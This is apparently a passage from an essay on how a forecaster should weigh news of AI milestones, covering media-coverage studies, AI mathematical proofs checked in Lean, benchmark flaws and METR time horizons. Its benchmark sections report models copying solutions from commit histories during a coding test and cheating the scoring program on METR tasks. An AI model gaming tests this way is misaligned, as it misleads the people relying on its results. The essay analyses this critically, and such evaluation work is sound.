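Researchers have studied whom AI stories quote and how positive the stories are. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry sources were almost twice as common as academic ones and six times as common as government ones. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company claimed to solve.

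Two Reuters Institute publications define the study's best-known figure, 33%, differently. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives it as the share of articles based on industry sources, while *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives it as industry's share of all individual sources. The data predate ChatGPT and describe a smaller, less contested industry.

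Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar view of journalists' dependence on companies after examining more than 50 articles in The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Several of the 18 pitfalls they list can make a milestone seem more impressive than it is: journalists treat company spokespeople as neutral, borrow promotional terms, leave the limitations to the end of the article, or print a figure such as "90% accuracy" without explaining how it was calculated. The list doesn't show how often these mistakes occur.

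More recent analyses make the press look less gullible. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles about AI from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Most contained no grandiose language, and complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand promises. Whom the journalist quoted made a large difference:

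| Sources in the article | Share of articles that stressed AI's benefits |
|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 71% |
| People with a stake and others | 46% |
| Nobody with a stake | 12% |

Part of this gap may arise because journalists planning a critical story seek out critics. The articles also date from July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT, when interest in AI had dipped, and they hardly used the term "artificial general intelligence".

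Journalists also do much of the interpreting themselves. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), human coders read 1,588 Swiss, German, British and American articles from 2020 to 2022 and recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists put forward 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4% and scientists 11.5%. Software was also used to count the named people who appeared as the subject of a sentence in the same articles, whether or not they interpreted anything. By that measure, politicians came first with 32.8%. Such percentages therefore depend a great deal on what researchers choose to count.

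The tone of press coverage of AI varies by region. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to classify articles published by 12 news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But 40.8% of the North American articles on other subjects were also negative, so much of the difference seems to come from how North American journalists write about all subjects. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found that 47% of 498 Danish articles about AI in companies were positive.

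These percentages don't measure how often reports are false, because an enthusiastic article may be accurate and a gloomy one may contain a false claim about how powerful a system is. The studies didn't check whether the reported achievements held up, and no published study appears to measure how often reported AI milestones turn out to be false or inflated. The 0.3 in the model is therefore a guess.

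A researcher could replace the guess fairly easily by collecting every milestone that a set of newspapers reported in one month, writing down the exact claims, and checking a year later which had held up. This would measure the share of reports that are false, which is the number the shortcut requires. That share is 37% in the model and is not the same as the 0.3.

### When the news comes late or never

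Coverage can also understate progress. The model that produced OpenAI's geometry result in May 2026 was unreleased, so the ability existed inside the company before outsiders could test it. Companies may keep a method secret to protect a lead, and journalists may miss a milestone at a company they seldom write about. Carma, a commercial media-measurement firm, puts OpenAI's share of company-level AI coverage in 2025 at 22% and Anthropic's at 4% in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation and Anthropic's 'good guy' play isn't changing that*.

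Secrecy makes the absence of a press report less informative. The original model assumes that the press reports 90% of true milestones, so if the date passes without a report, the forecast falls from 20% to 14%. If the press reports only half of them, the forecast falls only to 18%.

Silence still lowers the forecast, though some people take it as a sign that something big is coming. For them to be right, companies would have to be more secretive when AGI is near. Suppose the press has a 0.3 chance of reporting a milestone that has really been reached if AGI is near, and a 0.9 chance if it isn't. Silence would then raise the forecast to 25%, but a report of the milestone would lower it to 14%.

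A delay of a few months hardly matters for a forecast that runs to 2036. An advance hidden for years would matter more, but companies that depend on customers and investors have strong reasons to announce what they can do.

### Questions that change a report's weight

A reader can't look up the probabilities in the model, but some facts about a story show which way to move them.

Who measured a result matters because a company that grades its own system chooses the test, the settings and which scores to publish. ARC Prize ran its own tests on Astra, so OpenAI could not simply withhold a bad score. OpenAI made the video of Astra booking a tennis court, and viewers can't tell from it how many takes were needed.

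Press reports often leave out the number of attempts, but a reader can ask whether anyone announced the attempt in advance. The International Mathematical Olympiad takes place once a year with six problems, so a company can't enter a hundred of them and report only its best result. It can still enter quietly and say nothing if its system does badly, so an entry announced beforehand is better evidence than one revealed afterwards.

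An outside expert who comments to a journalist after reading the press release has judged only whether the claim is plausible. Checking the claim properly takes someone who has the full record, including the failures and the human interventions, and an incentive to find errors.

Who gains from a claim affects how likely someone is to make it if it is false, though it can't settle whether the claim is true. A company that is raising money benefits from announcing a milestone whether or not it is real, while a rival has little reason to confirm the result unless it is real. If the rival's confirmation lowers the chance of a false report from 0.3 to 0.05, the same milestone raises the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 31%, almost as much as if she had seen it herself.

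## What did checking find in AI's claimed mathematical results?

The 0.3 chance of a false report in the shop example was a guess. Mathematics is the best place to look for a firmer estimate, because outsiders can check a proof without seeing a company's accounts or trusting its choice of test. Between October 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic made a series of major mathematical claims, and outsiders examined the most prominent ones within days or weeks.

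### Erdős problems and the unit distance conjecture

Kevin Weil's claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems was discredited the same weekend he made it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected shortly after the post appeared. According to The Decoder, "open" on his site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* traces the mistake to a post by Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, about problems listed as open for which GPT-5 had found published solutions. Weil had misunderstood his colleague, so the false claim didn't come from GPT-5.

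The searches were useful in themselves. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by February AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column. Most of this help was literature search, but in at least two cases a language model constructed an original proof with little human input, so the claim Weil had wrongly made in October had become true on a small scale.

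Epoch AI's FrontierMath set of open Erdős problems provides the missing total needed to calculate a success rate. Of its 68 problems, AI systems solved two (3%) within a fixed budget and five in total (7%) across all attempts.

Checking was also hard work. In February, eleven mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, which gave AI systems about a week to solve ten problems whose solutions the mathematicians had found but not yet published. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that a model will write up a confident solution 90% of the time. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked over many of the submissions and found them largely bogus, though a few seemed possibly correct. Only the organisers had the expertise to judge them all.

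Howlett wrote at the time that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. This time the model had produced new mathematics, but OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried the model on.

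### What a Lean check guarantees

OpenAI's next big claim came with a proof in *Lean*, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel applies fixed rules of logic and rejects any step that doesn't follow. Mathematicians have used such software for years, but translating a proof into code by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

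A successful check shows that the code proves the statement written in it, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the one in the headline. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, illustrates the danger with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as valid code, although it would reject any proof of it.

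Anyone who knows Lean would spot that error. In other fields, the statement may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement needs about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

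The kernel can be faulty too. Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that could let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers usually guard against such bugs by writing versions of the kernel in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Once several checkers agree, a mistake in the statement is more likely than a mistake in the logic.

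### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems. One asks whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it doesn't always stay smooth, because its speed can become infinite in a finite time.

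Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents reached OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result in 88 hours, at a cost OpenAI put in the millions of dollars. Stan also wrote that OpenAI had not published the proof, but OpenAI's page, dated the same day, links to a written paper and a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) had already cited the Lean check as a reason for confidence. Articles available on the day of the announcement therefore gave different impressions of how believable the result was.

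One doubt was whether OpenAI had solved the intended problem. Its proof lets an outside force, such as stirring, push the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Clay's official statement offers four routes to the prize, and that both routes that involve a breakdown allow such a force. OpenAI had therefore answered the question as written. But many mathematicians also wanted to know whether a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it, and that remained open. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require that a proof has been in print for at least two years and that mathematicians generally accept it, so a formal verdict can't come before late 2028. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

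The other dispute was over credit. The night before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and then adopted their method. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used neither their prompts nor their proof. Bubeck said the model had solved one of the related problems by totally different means, though its solution to Navier–Stokes follows a method similar to theirs. Buckmaster also asked about drafts the pair had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed that his Codex prompts could not have influenced its system.

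The answer affects what the theorem shows about AI, but not whether the theorem is true. Choosing a promising approach is a large part of solving an open problem, so if the agents started from somebody else's approach, their success would be weaker evidence that AI can do such research alone. Even on OpenAI's account, the approach had human origins, since the proof relies on a use of forcing that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

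Four weeks after the announcement, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code contain different proofs. To bound one function, the paper uses four extra derivatives of another, while the closest theorem in the code needs five. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the discrepancy emerged only after two weeks of detailed checking and that OpenAI confirmed it.

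A much simpler example shows that a Lean check can support a theorem without supporting the paper that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof treated −1 as the double root, but the double root is 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the correct roots. The code compiled and the theorem was true, but the written proof was still wrong.

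Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the written proof and the code is a serious nuisance for mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, but it hardly matters to a forecaster who only wants to know whether an AI system found a proof. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That argument is about the worst possible texts, so it does not show how often mistranslations happen.

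On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown with no outside force. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they have not released, so nobody else can fully check the result yet.

### The 722 papers

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its models spent an average of three hours on each result, and that every paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

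By 12 November, a sign error had forced the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that had code. In about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so it can't verify that theorem. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard thinks it published while some of the formalisations were incomplete.

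The retraction rate is low, at three out of 722 (0.4%), but it depends on how many papers somebody has read closely, and few people could have worked through hundreds of specialised papers in five weeks. Buzzard knew of no reason to expect the remaining Lean tests to fail, but nobody had yet run them for many of the papers. The three retractions also had the same cause, so they are closer to one failure than to three.

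### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of the question of how little area a thin needle needs to turn around. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claimed a proof for every dimension. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The company released the AI's output for both so that experts could begin to work out what the results mean.

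The last was about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part. It did not publish the 1,147-page proof but gave it to a committee of five outside physicists.

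The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, 15 days after the announcement. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They published the code but not the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the result a "very important milestone". He said that it builds on a programme Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable head start for the mass gap, and guesses that a proof of it is far off.

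A day after the code appeared, a post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argued that OpenAI had misdescribed what it proved. The official statement excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also proves further properties, and the post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. OpenAI's press release had also claimed results about quarks and about extensions of the Standard Model of particle physics, on which the committee had released nothing. The post is polemical and calls such claims fraudulent, which goes well beyond its evidence. Its narrower point about the proof is strong because it quotes the exclusion word for word. Witten's praise doesn't answer that point, since a result can be a milestone without being half of the prize problem.

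### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how far the prime numbers deviate from their average spacing. On 20 November, the same day as the new Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved it. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code.

One day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The check was quick partly because experts had long since written and vetted a statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic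 had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own record of the checks, which found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported confirming that the Riemann proof addresses the real problem. Clay's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved the next day. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* was also out of date. It quotes a post from 24 November but says that nobody outside the two teams had yet reported such a confirmation for either proof.

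Nobody yet fully understands the proof, not even Alpöge, who wrote that his summary of some parts "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% sure that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know *why* the hypothesis is true. These complaints are about the result's value to mathematics and do not make the theorem less likely to be true.

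### What the record does to a failure rate

A forecaster who wants a base rate for false mathematical claims has to decide what counts as false. For OpenAI's claims since 2025, the rate depends on whether she judges the theorem or how the company presented it.

| OpenAI's claim | Was there a new theorem? | What outsiders found | Time until they reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems | No | The solutions were already in print | A weekend |
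| Navier–Stokes | Yes, according to the Lean check | The paper and the code contain different proofs | 4 weeks |
| 722 papers | Mostly unchecked | Three retractions, and about 38 Lean files without the main theorem | 5 weeks |
| Yang–Mills existence | Yes, according to the committee | Perhaps too weak to count towards the prize problem | 16 days |

The mathematics improved greatly in a year, but the descriptions of it were still imprecise. Dismissing the Navier–Stokes claim in September because of Weil's post would have been a serious mistake. But the Navier–Stokes result didn't justify believing every line of the Yang–Mills press release, since outsiders had seen no evidence for some of its claims.

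Laplace's rule, applied to the Erdős episode alone, counts no successes in one trial and gives the next claim a 1 in 3 chance of being true. That figure was out of date by the spring, because the models could by then find new proofs as well as old ones. The company had also changed its practice, and by September it was attaching code that anyone could run.

She could still have reached a sensible view by using that code. If a Lean proof that outsiders can compile is 50 times as likely to exist when the theorem is true as when it isn't (an illustrative figure), her odds would go from 1:2 to 25:1, a probability of 96%. A reader who started at 90% would end up above 99%. With evidence this strong, the claimant's past record barely matters, though it matters much more for the results OpenAI announced alongside Yang–Mills without releasing anything.

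Reliability can also get worse. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October complained that secrecy about new results makes needless errors more likely. Rivalry may do the same, since it rewards whoever announces first. A forecaster should therefore give recent claims more weight than old ones, and compare a new claim with others that came with the same kind of evidence, even those from different companies.

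### What a true theorem says about AGI

Once the forecaster accepts that AI systems have solved famous problems, she must still estimate how likely that would be if AGI were not near. Automatic checking makes it a good deal more likely. A model can produce thousands of flawed arguments, and Lean will reject them without a mathematician having to read any. For Navier–Stokes, 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work in total, and only one line of argument had to succeed. An AI system that runs a shop can't place 10,000 orders for milk and keep only the best one. Companies can also use automatic checks in training, because the checks show at once which attempts to reinforce, but medicine and materials science have no equivalent of Lean.

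Suppose that in the summer of 2026 our forecaster, at 20% for near-term AGI, had asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem by the end of the year. If she had said 30% with AGI near and 10% otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and the success would raise her forecast to 43%. If she had taken checking and search into account, she might have said 25% rather than 10% for the case where AGI isn't near. The ratio would then be 1.2, and her forecast would rise only to 23%. The danger is that she might choose the 25% afterwards, to explain away a result she hadn't expected. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. But even a surprising result can have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

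She shouldn't multiply in a separate ratio for each theorem either. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, the 722 papers and the three October results within seven weeks, and all of them probably reflect the same advance in its unreleased models. The Riemann proof is more independent evidence because it came from another company's model. But the proof was partly Alpöge's work. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, after which, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

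Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a far more alarming conclusion. He called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and stressed that people had named it in advance. If they had predicted that only a dangerously advanced system could prove it, the proof would be strong evidence by the standard of stating one's update beforehand. The best-known example of naming it is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which imagines an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The scenario illustrates how a harmless goal could have terrible consequences, but it doesn't predict that a much weaker system would be unable to find the proof.

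The best argument for a larger update is that AI research involves a lot of mathematics and code. Understanding AI suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, so the same skill might speed up progress towards AGI. But it also allows that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A forecaster who expects AGI to arrive through automated AI research should therefore use a higher likelihood ratio for these theorems than one who thinks messy tasks are the main obstacle.

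## What does a record score show about general ability?

A test score matters only as a sign of what the system would do on other tasks, because the examiners already have the answers. So a reader has to know how the system got its answers and how closely the questions resemble the rest of the work that people do. By contrast, a mathematician can confirm a theorem in Lean without knowing how the model found the proof.

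### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming. OpenAI published it in August 2024, with 500 tasks from open-source software projects. Each task gives the model a project's code and a description of a bug, and the model succeeds if its fix passes automated tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI advised the industry to stop relying on it.

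Some models had been trained on the questions, because the projects are public and AI companies had used them as training text, along with the repairs that human programmers eventually made. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of those repairs. Suppose a capable model solves 90% of problems, while a weak one solves 10% of new problems but 80% of those in its training data. If every problem is new, the capable model is 9 times as likely to solve a given one. If half were in the weak model's training data, the weak model solves 45%, and the capable model is only twice as likely to succeed.

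The answer key was faulty too. According to Useful Machines, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected repairs that worked, and some problem descriptions left out what the tests required. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole set. If they rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score only 84%. (The true ceiling is uncertain, since a flawed test may still accept some correct repairs, and the audit left out the problems that o3 could solve.)

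The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The models may have been running out of problems whose tests would accept a correct answer, so the slow rise didn't necessarily mean that AI programming ability was levelling off. A score of 95% would have been suspicious, because some tests check for requirements that the problem doesn't state, and a model can meet those only by guessing or remembering them.

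OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, but withdrew that advice too some months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new test's tasks are broken. A programmer who independently checked the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and complained that some tests required the exact names the original developers had given to parts of their code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test. It had found that some models, instead of recalling solutions from memory, copied them from the projects' commit histories (logs of past changes to the code), which were available during the test.

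Leaked test questions raise scores and errors in the answer key lower them, but the two effects don't necessarily cancel out. Their sizes differ between tests and between models, so they can even change which model ranks first.

### Training aimed at the test

A company can also prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions. *How to game the METR plot* explains how this could work for METR's time horizons. Many of METR's tasks come from HCAST, a collection with a published description of each task. By the post's count, only 14 tasks fall in the range of a few hours that then mattered most for the leading models. Most of these are cybersecurity puzzles or exercises in training small AI models. A company could buy or generate thousands of similar exercises and train its model on them.

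The post describes an opportunity but contains no proof that any company took it. OpenAI has openly aimed to improve its coding models at this kind of work, but it has commercial reasons to do so regardless of what METR measures. A model trained this way does get better at cybersecurity puzzles, but that doesn't mean it improved equally at everything else that takes a person three hours.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

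To take most of these tests, a model needs a *harness*, the software that passes it the questions, gives it tools and memory, and controls whether it can retry. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, each obtained with a different harness.

In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote as it played. Its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to fit in its memory. With it, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize tested several levels of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

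| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none than in the first at maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run, because it didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly. In the games it solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and took less than a third of the time.

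Which score is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves, so there is a good case for letting Astra keep its reasoning. A customer who buys Astra with those memory features also gets the system that scored 99.9%.

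Comparing scores from different harnesses is harder to defend. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a comparison that spread widely after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web admits that its own launch story made the same comparison.

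Sol's low score had been misleading. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations had tripled its results. In one game, Sol now solved all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. If the same tripling applied to the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%. So readers who relied on the published numbers probably underestimated Sol in the summer and then overestimated the jump in September, though the jump was very large on either harness.

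### Why tests fill up so quickly

A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, though the test's flaws make it hard to tell how much of the final score reflected ability. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was saturated in less than six months, at least with the Provider Adapter. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and already described the larger set as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February (METR, 2026).

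Rapid saturation of a test is weaker evidence of general ability than it seems, because designers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't. A test that models already pass would be useless. Imagine 1,000 tasks, of which today's best model can do 700. A designer builds a test from the other 300, and the model scores zero. If next year's model can do the original 700 and half of the other 300, the top test score rises from 0% to 50%, while the share of all tasks that the best model can do rises from 70% to 85%.

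The designer is also limited to weaknesses that she knows how to test. A good test needs clear instructions and answers that are easy to mark, which excludes a lot of ordinary work. Once models have learned everything on the test, the weaknesses that nobody could turn into questions may have changed little.

If models usually saturate new tests within two years, whether or not AGI is near, one more saturated test has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Saturation within six months is stronger evidence if the test's designers had good reason to expect it to take three years, provided they recorded that expectation beforehand.

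Percentage scores also only rank models by ability. A rise from 50% to 60% might take a small improvement or an enormous one, depending on how hard the next tenth of the questions is. To estimate how far away AGI is, a forecaster needs a unit that represents the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale.

### How METR turns scores into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people. METR had noticed that AI systems often have the knowledge for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together, as it explained in its 2025 summary of the paper, which has the same title. Tasks that take people longer should therefore be harder for models too, and the time a human expert needed did strongly predict whether a model would succeed.

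METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it now measures a model:

1. METR collects well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with a result that a program can mark.
2. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
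3. The model attempts each task six times, which makes roughly 1,000 runs.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the model's time horizon.

The curve is *logistic*, which means the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles. For Claude Opus 4.5, the curve crosses 80% at 49 minutes and 50% at about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its numbers from METR's data file. So the model's odds drop from 4:1 to 1:1 as tasks become six times longer, or by about 40% with each doubling.

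A horizon of five hours refers to tasks that take people about five hours, which models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

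METR also doesn't count a set of separate problems as one long task. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Similarly, the hundred years of continuous work behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof isn't a hundred-year time horizon, because much of that work was done by many agents searching at the same time.

Before METR fits the curve, its reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and they may change how those runs are scored. Suppose a model passes 16 of 31 long tasks, six of them by cheating. Its success rate is 52% if the reviewers count cheating as success, 40% if they exclude those six tasks, and 32% if they count cheating as failure. With a curve as steep as Opus 4.5's, counting cheating as success gives a horizon almost three times as long as counting it as failure.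 Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it didn't cheat may prefer to exclude the six tasks, while someone who wants to use it for work has reason to count them as failures.

### How fast the horizon is growing

METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could manage tasks of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, could manage tasks of 50 minutes. Later estimates show faster growth and depend more on the starting date. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though in March it corrected an error that had affected its measurements. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* summarises the same January data as tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every 110 days, and forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Most people now quote a doubling time of four months.

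These differences greatly affect extrapolations. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 35-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold.

METR's doubling time is nevertheless more robust than its time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, since those tasks must be harder than the successful times suggest.

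The two results are consistent, because if METR's professionals all took twice as long as they should have, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons would still double at the same pace. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

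Doublings of the time horizon may also be unequal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress before 2025 look less impressive. The uneven difficulty can't explain the growth since then, because the leading models have been working on tasks longer than 30 minutes, where Fithian finds that difficulty rises steadily.

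The measure also has too few long tasks. METR raised the number of its longest tasks from 14 to 31 in January but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that intervals become this wide when a model nears the top of the scale, and that METR has often had to guess how long the tasks would take people.

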